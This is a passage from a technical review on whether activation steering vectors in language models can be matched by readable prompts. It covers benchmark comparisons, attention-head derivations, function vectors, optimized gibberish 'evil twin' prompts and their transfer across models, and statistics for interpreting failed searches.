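| Difference-of-means vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse-autoencoder latent | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Best trained direction at one layer | 0.618 | 0.903 |
| Trained directions at all layers, with strength varying by token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The instruction scored three to four times as high as a difference-of-means vector. Only methods that intervene more heavily scored higher than the instruction. One of these, HyperSteer, scored 0.742 and 1.091. It is a network that turns a written steering instruction into an intervention, so every intervention it produces has a corresponding text.

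A high AxBench score doesn't make the instruction a good inverse of any of these vectors, because AxBench measures how well a method produces a named concept, not whether two methods produce the same replies. The ratings behind the scores show that the replies differ. On Gemma-2-2B, replies steered by the best all-layer method were rated higher than the instruction's for presence of the concept (1.064 against 0.719) but lower for relevance to the question (1.427 against 1.760).

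For personality traits, instructions also did far better than simple vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each steering method's strength until its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones, then had a judge rate the trait from 0 to 100. Averaged over three traits, difference-of-means vectors scored 28.9, 30.2 and 34.8 on three models, compared with 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for the instructions. An instruction this much stronger than the vector is a poor match for it. A milder one, such as "be slightly flattering", might come closer, but the comparison did not vary the wording of the instructions.

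A steering vector can also improve compliance with the instruction it comes from. On requests for a particular format, such as a title or no commas, instructions alone succeeded 61.8% to 85.7% of the time on four models. Adding a trained direction at one layer raised this to between 83.2% and 93.1%, but made the replies somewhat less coherent. Heyman and Vandeputte had trained these directions only on replies that followed the instruction, so a direction may reflect what the instruction does when it works, and the instruction alone doesn't always work.

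Zhu and Zhu found a similar case with prefix steering, which steers the model only briefly at the start of its reply. Prompting did well at positive sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a math problem in a box, but steering did better at making the model give that answer in plain text. They suggest that the models already tend to box math answers, so a prompt asking for plain text has to override that habit. They tried only one short system prompt per task, so a longer or more insistent prompt might work as well as steering.

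Their measurements also show why a more useful prompt can be a less accurate inverse of a steering vector. Steering throughout the reply often lowered accuracy on test questions, and a short prefix preserved more of it. If a vector makes a model polite but worse at multiple-choice questions, a prompt that makes it polite without the loss is more useful in practice, but the resulting output distribution is further from the steered model's.

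### How close the activations come

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured the match inside the model. They trained interventions to reproduce the shifts that an instruction causes at each layer and token of a reply. The most flexible version has one direction per layer, and a small probe sets the strength at each token from the activation $a$ there:

$$\lambda(a) = \max(0,\; a\cdot w + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned. The probe can leave most tokens alone and push hard on a few. Prompting works in much the same way, with the largest shifts at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn more or less sycophantic.

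For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the intervention produced activations that, from layer 10 onward, were closer to the prompted ones than those of another instruction asking for the same trait. The intervention and the instruction are therefore counterparts by the standard set earlier, that an inverse should match about as well as paraphrases match each other. Constant vectors also came close when they covered all layers. A constant vector at layer 16 produced a shift at layer 26 that had begun to resemble the prompt's uneven pattern, apparently because later layers redistributed it.

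However, all of these matches were found by starting with a text and searching for an intervention, whereas a person with a steering vector needs to go from the vector to a text. The successful copies also use many directions with adjustable strengths. A single constant vector is much simpler, so it may not lie near the shift produced by any instruction. As noted earlier, some formatting instructions don't even have a good one-direction copy.

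The vectors that copy a prompt are not unique either. Besides the low similarity between all-layer methods described earlier, vectors trained for a single layer were nearly perpendicular to the all-layer vectors at the same layer. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute this to the joint training, in which each layer's vector also has to work for the layers after it. A candidate text therefore can't be rejected just because the vector distilled from it has a low cosine similarity to the original steering vector, since the two vectors could still have similar effects on the activations.

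### When a shift in one token equals an added token

For a single attention head, Zhu and Zhu show exactly how a steering shift can replace a prompt token. Let $t$ be the last token of the input, with activation $h_t$, and let $p$ be a token that a prompt would add after it, with activation $h_p$. A later token has the query $q$. The head multiplies activations by the matrix $W_K$ to get keys and by $W_V$ to get values. Before normalization, token $j$ receives the weight

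$$a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot W_K h_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by $a_j$.

With the prompt, tokens $t$ and $p$ together have the weight $a_t + a_p$ and contribute $a_t v_t + a_p v_p$ to the weighted sum. Steering has only token $t$ to work with. If $r$ is the shift added to $h_t$, the head's output is the same when the steered token has the pair's combined weight and the pair's average value:

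$$a_t' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v_t' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}.$$

Suppose values are single numbers, with $a_t = 1$, $v_t = 2$, $a_p = 3$ and $v_p = 6$. The other tokens have a total weight of 4 and an average value of 1. The prompted head outputs $(2 + 18 + 4)/8 = 3$. A steered token with weight 4 and value 5 also gives $(20 + 4)/8 = 3$. Without the prompt or steering, the output would be $(2+4)/5 = 1.2$.

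To find $r$, start with the value. Let $m = a_p/(a_t+a_p)$ be the added token's share of the pair's weight. The value condition becomes

$$W_V r = m\,W_V(h_p - h_t),$$

so $r$ can be $m(h_p - h_t)$ plus any vector $u$ that the value matrix sends to zero. Such a $u$ can still change the key, and the weight condition determines how much it has to:

$$q\cdot W_K r = \sqrt{d_k}\,\ln\frac{a_t+a_p}{a_t}.$$

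Suppose there is a direction $z$ with $W_V z = 0$ and $q\cdot W_K z \neq 0$. Adding the right multiple of $z$ then satisfies the weight condition without disturbing the value:

$$r = m(h_p-h_t) + \frac{\sqrt{d_k}\,\ln\frac{a_t+a_p}{a_t} - m\,q\cdot W_K(h_p-h_t)}{q\cdot W_K z}\;z.$$

The formula contains $q$, so the shift is computed for one later token. If another token's query gives $p$ a weight of 1 instead of 3 and nothing else changes, the prompted output is $(2+6+4)/6 = 2$, while the steered output is still 3. The outputs are guaranteed to match if the new query changes neither the difference between its scores for $p$ and $t$ nor the amount by which $r$ raises the score of $t$. For a longer prompt, this condition includes more score differences.

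A layer has many heads, and they all receive the same $r$. Zhu and Zhu construct an example with two heads where each head alone has a suitable shift, but no single shift works for both. Matching both outputs would require a number $u$ for which $u/(1+e^u)$ is about 0.42, and this expression never exceeds $1/e \approx 0.37$. However, the heads' errors can cancel when the layer combines their outputs, so matching every head separately isn't always necessary. The derivation also leaves out normalization and positional encoding.

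Zhu and Zhu don't run the equations backward, from a given steering vector to a token, but the algebra is short. Suppose $\alpha v$ raises the attention score of token $t$ by $s$, so that its weight becomes $a_t e^s$. The added token would need

$$a_p = a_t(e^s - 1), \qquad v_p = v_t + \frac{e^s}{e^s-1}\,W_V\,\alpha v.$$

Weights are positive, so these conditions have a solution only if $s$ is positive, meaning that steering increases attention to the token it modifies. Even then, some real token must have both the required weight and the required value at that layer. Because the vocabulary is finite, the best match will generally be approximate. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a token that violates them could still produce the right output for a particular query.

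The forward construction is somewhat related to ordinary steering vectors. In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu solved for the shift that best copied the attention effect of a safety instruction across all heads. This shift had a positive cosine similarity with the difference-of-means vector for safety at every layer they checked, which they describe as partial alignment.

### Function vectors and the natural activation

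A steering vector can have an obvious text counterpart and still work quite differently from that text. Function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024, are an example. Suppose a prompt contains ten English-to-Spanish demonstrations, such as "dog" followed by "perro", and then a new word to translate. Shuffling the Spanish words among the demonstrations hides the task. Researchers make a function vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over many prompts with correct pairs. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a shuffled prompt restores the translation. The readable counterpart is the correct set of demonstrations.

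In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether the function vector recreates the activation that correct demonstrations produce. They chose a task and layer where steering worked well, using translation for a Llama model and changing present-tense verbs to past tense for a Qwen model. On 64 new prompts per model, they measured how much each intervention raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to an alternative. As a reference, they copied the last token's activations from the prompt with correct demonstrations into the shuffled prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. This gave the correct answer on all 64 prompts in both models.

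| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activation at all later layers (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| Copy it at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add it, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

Copying the activation from the correct demonstrations at one layer had almost no effect. The function vector worked, but it was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen (210.80 against 2.74) and 26 times as long in Llama (20.22 against 0.78). A shift of 2.74 can bring an activation at most 1.3% closer to a target 210.80 away. A search that minimized distance at this layer would therefore score the correct and shuffled demonstrations almost the same, even though the correct ones are the ones that work.

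Part of the reason must be that text affects the model at more than one location. When one activation is copied, the later layers still attend to the shuffled demonstrations at the earlier tokens. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the task may be encoded at other positions, spread over several activations or formed in later layers. Their result therefore applies only to the site they chose and to one task per model, which they picked because steering was strong.

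Text and vector also behaved differently in two further tests. When the experimenters kept the task but changed the labels that stood for the answers, the unedited models followed the new labels. The steering effect did not switch with them, and part of it stayed tied to the old label. So text and vector can match on the original prompts but differ on a variant. In Qwen, the vector also wasn't specific to its task. Three other directions of the same length, including a function vector for a different task, had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, at least as large as the intended vector's. For a vector like this, "turn verbs into the past tense" is a better description of the test it passed than of the vector itself.

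Shih and colleagues also found an edit that acts like a change of text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle in which the model applies a series of moves and writes down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the activation at the written state so that it represented the opposite bit, while the written letter stayed the same. The model then applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for similar control edits. The natural text counterpart of this edit is the same record with the other letter in it. A function vector for the first version reached the intended next state 64.3% of the time, but only 5.7% to 13.4% of its squared length lay in the directions that held the state. An edit that acts like a change of text and one that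 doesn't can therefore have fairly similar success rates.

### One belief, different internal states

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow et al., 2025) argues that prompts and steering vectors both change the model's belief in a latent concept. If so, examples in a prompt could replace a steering vector by shifting that belief by the same amount.

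A simple version of this idea applies Bayes' rule to log-odds. Suppose the log-odds that a reply should be in German start at −5, and each German example in the prompt adds 1. Seven examples bring the log-odds to 2, a probability of 0.88. A steering vector that adds 7 has the same effect, and so does a vector that adds 4 combined with three examples. On this account, a vector's readable counterpart is any text that adds the same amount to the log-odds.

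Mishra and colleagues look at activations instead, and prove that no prompt produces exactly the steered activations. In their experiments, demonstrations that shifted Llama's behavior in the vector's direction didn't bring its activations closer to the steered ones. They also say at one point that no real prompt produces steered behavior, but their theorems don't show this.

The two positions mostly concern different grades of inverse. The shared-belief claim is about the loosest grades, which require only similar output distributions or the same judged behavior, while Mishra and colleagues' proof is about the strictest, which requires identical activations. Both can be right, because many internal states can express the same degree of belief.

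The views do conflict if someone takes the belief account to mean that steering and prompting are interchangeable in every later computation. The changed labels in Shih and colleagues' experiment are a small test of this, since a belief about the task should carry over when only the labels change, and the function vectors' effect didn't. Those vectors were unusually long, so shorter ones could still fit the belief account.

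In Zhu and Zhu's prefix-steering experiments, a vector added at the start of the reply could still determine the format of the final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. The vector may have set a belief that the model then kept. But early steering also changes the first words of the reply, which remain in the model's input as it continues, and this could explain the effect too. Zhu and Zhu note that their experiments can't distinguish these explanations. Replacing the steered opening with an ordinary one, while keeping the steered activation, would separate them.

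### Which vectors the evidence covers

Nearly all the vectors in these comparisons come from behaviors that people could already describe, such as politeness, flattery, a missing comma, Spanish translation or the past tense. This is partly because a comparison with prompting needs a prompt, which excludes vectors without a name. The instructions' good scores therefore apply to named concepts and give little evidence of how often an arbitrary vector has a readable counterpart.

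AxBench comes closest to an exception, because its concepts come from a random sample of latents that a sparse autoencoder found without labels. But each latent needed a description before anyone could write the prompt or instruct the judge. The judge looks for the described concept, so if adding a latent changes the replies in some other way, the latent gets a low score and the change goes unrecorded. The low scores of 0.151 and 0.191 could therefore mean that the latents have little effect, or that they have effects their descriptions don't cover.

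Comparing the replies directly would distinguish these cases. For each latent, a judge could read replies from the steered model and from the model prompted with the label, then decide whether both sets differ from ordinary replies in the same way. The same test would work for vectors from fine-tuned models, with a verbalizer's description in place of the label. Vectors that clearly change the replies but fail this test with every available description would be the first real candidates for having no readable counterpart.

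## What follows when only unreadable strings work

If a token search finds a gibberish string that has the same effect as a steering vector, and every search for a readable one fails, the vector may still have a readable counterpart. Experiments in which a readable answer existed from the start show why failed searches don't rule one out.

### Gibberish twins of ordinary prompts

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues began with an ordinary prompt $p^*$, sampled replies $d_1, \dots, d_n$ to it, and searched for another prompt $p$ that makes the same replies likely. They estimate the KL divergence between the two prompts' replies as

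$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ln P(d_i \mid p^*) - \ln P(d_i \mid p)\bigr].$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, so the search only has to maximize the total log-probability of the replies under $p$. The search doesn't need the original prompt, so it could also run on replies from a steered model.

They ran GCG with Vicuna-7B on 100 prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, using 100 sampled replies for each. For comparison, they gave GPT-4 the same replies and asked it to guess the prompt.

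| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | Divergence | Searched string | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |

These divergences cover whole replies rather than single tokens. At the garbled string's divergence of 4.4, a typical reply is about $e^{4.4} \approx 81$ times less probable under the string than under the original prompt. At the sensible guess's divergence of 16.3, it is about 12 million times less probable under the guess. By this measure, the garbled string is a much better substitute for the original prompt.

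The original prompt has a divergence of zero, so in every case there was a readable solution better than the one the search found. The search returned gibberish because its objective did not reward readability and there are far more unreadable strings than readable ones. Finding an unreadable solution therefore does not show that no readable one exists. But the study can't show how often steering vectors have readable inverses, because all of its targets came from readable prompts.

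### How well the twins transfer

Melamed and colleagues also gave 100 of the strings found on Vicuna-7B to other models and had GPT-4 rate how well each reply answered the original prompt, from 1 to 3. The table shows how many strings got the top rating.

| Model | Strings with the top rating |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 71 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 62 |
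| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 |

The strings got the top rating only 71 times on the model they came from, so the drop on most of the other models was small. But these searches started from GPT-4's readable guesses, and many of the final strings still contain phrases from those guesses, such as "first ever atomic". The strings may transfer mainly because of these leftover phrases.

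A second test used Pythia models of seven sizes, and these searches started from arbitrary tokens. Strings moved between the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model matched worse in both directions than strings found on the receiving model. Strings from the smallest model had an average divergence of 28.5 on the 6.9-billion model, compared with 19.7 for that model's own strings. Strings from the 6.9-billion model had a divergence of 18.0 on the smallest, compared with 13.3 for its own. Melamed and colleagues conclude that strings transfer very well from larger models to smaller ones, which is true in the sense that the 6.9-billion model's strings had a lower divergence on the smallest model than on the model where they were found.

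### What the garbled strings mean to a model

Some of the twins are easier to interpret than they look. Starting from arbitrary tokens, a search for a twin of "When were atomic weapons first used?" found a string containing "Cuando" (Spanish for "when"), "nuclear" and the beginning of a Russian word for "used". The string isn't fluent, but a reader with a dictionary could work out the topic.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched directly for strings that preserve meaning. They shuffled the words of a sentence, inserted exclamation marks, and then swapped tokens to make two 7-billion-parameter models more likely to translate the string back into the original sentence. They then asked models ordinary questions about each garbled passage. One set of passages stated facts about invented entities, so that models couldn't answer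 from memory. The other consisted of 100 simple math word problems. The table gives average accuracy separately for the models used in the search and for five others, including GPT-4o.

| Version of the passage | Invented facts, search models | Invented facts, other models | Word problems, search models | Word problems, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
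| Shuffled words with inserted symbols | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Searched string | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

The searched strings preserved most of the simple facts, even for models that had no part in the search, but much less of the word problems. They did much better than the shuffled words, so the search added something. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the strings inevitably keep some of the original words, and when the researchers excluded those words, the results were much worse. Part of the meaning therefore lies in ordinary words that a person could also pick out.

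Duan and colleagues also found that as the model read the question, its internal representation of a garbled passage became more similar to its representation of the original, especially at words related to the passage. They warn that a string may behave differently from its original in an unrelated context. A string that matches a steering vector on one set of questions could likewise fail on another.

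In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) tested which tokens matter in such strings. They searched for ten-token strings that make a model produce exactly the same continuation as a passage of ordinary text does, and studied 208 of them for Pythia-6.9B. In 73.2% of the strings, they could delete at least one token without changing the continuation. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers that they could replace with hundreds of unrelated tokens. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token was almost impossible to replace, and it usually led naturally into the continuation.

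They then marked the tokens that looked important, with both the string and its continuation in view. The tokens they marked had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so people can partly read such strings once they know the effect. Someone trying to find out what a steering vector does would not know the effect yet.

Ordinary prompts behave similarly. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original passages without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important.

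Some unreadable strings have no useful keywords. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained a small model on children's stories with a vocabulary of whole words, so its strings couldn't contain word fragments. The twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and shares only the word "Tom" with the original. Removing the twin's final period changed the output far more than removing any other token.

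The same study found that searched strings use rarer tokens than natural prompts. A simple classifier could tell the two apart from a few entries of the last token's activation, even though both produced similar outputs. But in most layers, setting those entries to zero disrupted both kinds of prompt about equally. Unusual activations are therefore weak evidence that a string works through a mechanism that readable text can't use.

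### Four explanations for the missing readable text

When an unreadable string works but the search for a readable one fails, there are at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

| Explanation | Observation that would favor it |
|---|---|
| The search missed a readable text | Restarts end with very different scores, or a better starting text improves the result |
| The readable text must be longer | The match keeps improving as the search allows longer fluent text |
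| The string exploits a quirk of one model | The string works on unseen prompts but fails on other models |
| The target has no good verbal description | A soft prompt works on unseen prompts, but a readable search with a high success rate on known cases fails at every length |

One of the Alpaca prompts was "I started eating healthier." The four versions of the search ended with divergences between 17.7 and 26.7, although the prompt itself has a divergence of zero. GPT-4's guesses were all requests, such as one to explain improvements in eating habits, but the prompt is a statement. A proposer that expects instructions can miss an easy answer like this one.

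The starting point also had a large effect. Searches that began from GPT-4's guess came closer to the original than searches from arbitrary tokens on 90 of the 100 prompts. Cardoso and colleagues report the same problem in their searches for strings that activate a chosen latent, which often ended at very different scores depending on where they began. If several restarts reach about the same score, they are less likely to have missed a text, but they could still all have missed the same one.

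**The readable text may need to be longer.** Fluent text carries less information per token, so a fair search has to allow it more tokens than an unreadable string. Running the readable search at, for example, 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens would test this. Each length needs several restarts so that one lucky run isn't mistaken for an effect of length. If the match stops improving early, length probably isn't the problem. Rakotonirina and colleagues found such a plateau for unreadable strings. Fewer than ten tokens were usually not enough to produce the target continuation, while using more than ten only added useless tokens.

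The sweep should score behavior or output probabilities as well as activation distance, because the extra content in a longer text also increases the distance.

An unreadable string may work only because of a quirk of one model. Akar's German suffix for Gemma-2-2B, for example, almost never worked on Gemma-2-9B. Rare tokens are one possible cause. Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest that models may have had too little training on some of them, which could give these tokens an unusually strong influence on the search. If a string fails on new prompts in the same model, the problem is instead that it is overfitted to the questions used in the search.

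We can learn little about the vector from an unreadable string that works because of a quirk. Such a string isn't evidence against a readable prompt that reproduces the vector's effect, so the search for one should continue unchanged.

There may be no good description of the effect in words. If even a well-trained soft prompt can't reproduce the effect, text of that length in that position probably can't either. If the soft prompt works, some input embeddings can produce the effect, but words may not be able to. The soft prompt also needs enough training data. When Melamed and colleagues tested one prompt on Pythia-1.4B, a soft prompt trained on sampled replies came closer to the original prompt's behavior as they increased the number of replies.

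Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) show by accident, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, that a failed description is weaker evidence than it seems. They added a new word to Gemma-3-4B's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, so that "Give me a [new word] answer" led to a chosen kind of reply. The new word is in effect a one-vector soft prompt. They then asked the model what the word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's answer, a test they call plug-in evaluation.

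The table shows how much of the gap between ordinary replies and the training examples each version closed.

| Concept | New word | Model's long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence replies | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The model's descriptions did poorly on the third concept, even though "use the word 'like' often" describes it well. Someone who didn't know how Hewitt and colleagues had made the training examples might have concluded that the new word's meaning was hard to describe.

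### Testing the search on known instructions

The four explanations are hard to separate without knowing how often the search finds a readable prompt when one exists. The decisive control is to run the search on vectors that came from known instructions.

1. Write a varied set of instructions that the model can follow. Akar first tried Turkish for the language vector and switched to German because the models' knowledge of Turkish seemed limited. A failure on a behavior the model can't produce well would say little about the search.
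2. Build a steering vector from each instruction by averaging the shift it causes over many questions. Keep the vectors that reproduce the behavior.
3. Run the readable search on each vector with the same length limit, compute budget and success threshold as for the unknown vector. Neither the search nor any model that proposes text may see the instruction.
4. Count a recovery when the text reproduces the vector's effect on new questions. It need not repeat the instruction's wording.

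Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the unknown vector has a readable inverse, and let $s$ be the share of known cases the search recovers. If the search never reports a success when no inverse exists, Bayes' rule gives the probability that one exists after a failure:

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 0.7 and a search recovers 60% of the known cases, so it misses 40%. If that search fails, the probability that a readable inverse exists is still $0.28/(0.28+0.30) \approx 0.48$. With a recovery rate of 95%, the probability is $0.035/(0.035+0.30) \approx 0.10$. These inputs are illustrative, since there seem to be no published measurements of $\pi$ or the recovery rate for steering vectors. The next table varies both.

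| Probability before the search | 30% recovered | 60% recovered | 95% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Someone who is initially 90% confident that a readable inverse exists should still think it fairly possible after a very good search fails. If they start at 70%, a failed search lowers the probability to 5% only if the search recovers about 98% of known cases.

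The control also has to include many known instructions. If the search recovers 19 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true recovery rate runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. If the true rate is 75%, a failed search leaves the probability at 0.37, compared with 0.10 if the rate is 95%. If the search recovers 95 of 100, the lower end of the interval is about 89%, which leaves the probability at about 0.2 after a failure.

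The recovery rate also depends heavily on the threshold for success. Melamed and colleagues' search with a fluency penalty gives a rough idea of how much, although its strings were still far from fluent. Across the first twelve prompts in their list of results, the divergences ran from 0.6 to 26.7. The search recovered six of the twelve if a recovery means a divergence below 4, and ten if the limit is 13. A failed search would lower a starting probability of 0.7 to 0.54 under the strict limit and to 0.28 under the lenient one. A researcher should therefore set the threshold before running the search on the unknown vector.

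A second kind of search helps only to the extent that it recovers prompts the first one misses. If each search recovers 60% of known cases and they fail independently, both miss the same case 16% of the time, and a double failure lowers the probability that a readable prompt exists from 0.7 to 0.27. But the same vectors are probably hard for both. Counting the known cases in the control that neither search recovers would measure this overlap directly.

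A more serious limit is that vectors built from instructions may be easier to invert than the vector in question. A recovery rate measured on them applies most directly to other vectors built the same way. For a vector that comes from fine-tuning or unsupervised search, the true rate could be much lower, and failing to find a readable prompt would then be weaker evidence than the formula suggests. One partial remedy is to build control vectors from labeled examples, leaving the instruction out of the activations. For example, a researcher could prompt a model to write curt replies, run those replies through the model without the prompt, average the activations, and check whether the search recovers a request for curtness.

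### Readable text that works by association

Finding a fluent text that reproduces a vector's effect also doesn't show that the text accurately describes the vector, because the model may associate the text with that effect for other reasons.

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word they had trained to produce single-sentence replies, one of its answers was "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Both models come from Google, so it is unclear whether an unrelated model would respond the same way.

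If a search for a prompt that matches a brevity steering vector returned "Give me a lack answer", the prompt would use ordinary English words and pass a behavioral test, even on a second model, but few readers would guess from it that the vector shortens replies.

A longer description can mislead in a less obvious way. Hewitt and colleagues trained another new word on deliberately incorrect replies. The model described such replies as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", with truncated sentences and missing words. The model's long description of this concept closed 127% of the gap in plug-in evaluation, more than the new word itself did. The judge rated only how wrong the replies were, and would presumably rate a garbled reply as wrong too. A description of incoherence could therefore score highly for a word that means something closer to "confidently mistaken".

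A vector with no good description could still be triggered by fluent text, for the same reason. Suppose a vector gives replies a mood that nobody can name, and the opening lines of some poem produce the same mood. Judged by behavior, the lines would be a readable inverse of the vector, but they would not describe the mood. Finding a readable prompt therefore doesn't prove that the vector's effect can be described.

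Some questions can show whether a text describes what a vector does or is only associated with it, because the replies would differ in the two cases. Suppose the text found for the German vector is "I grew up in Hamburg." Both the text and the vector may lead to German replies, but if someone asks where to buy good bread, the prompted model may recommend bakeries in Hamburg, while steering with the vector should not make the model mention the city. A judge would see this difference by comparing whole replies, but not by checking only their language.

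Paraphrasing is another way to test whether a text works because of what it says. If it does, other wordings of the same request should also work. "Reply in one sentence" can be reworded in many ways that still shorten replies, while a word such as "lack" may lose its effect when replaced with "shortage" or "absence". The test won't catch every text that works by association, because paraphrases of "I grew up in Hamburg" would probably also lead to German replies.

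A search that tries thousands of texts and keeps the best may also keep some that pass only by luck. If one unrelated sentence in a thousand passed the success test by chance on a small set of questions, a search over 10,000 sentences would find about ten. Testing on new questions eliminates most of them. People could then try to predict the steered model's replies from each remaining text alone, to show which texts describe its behavior.
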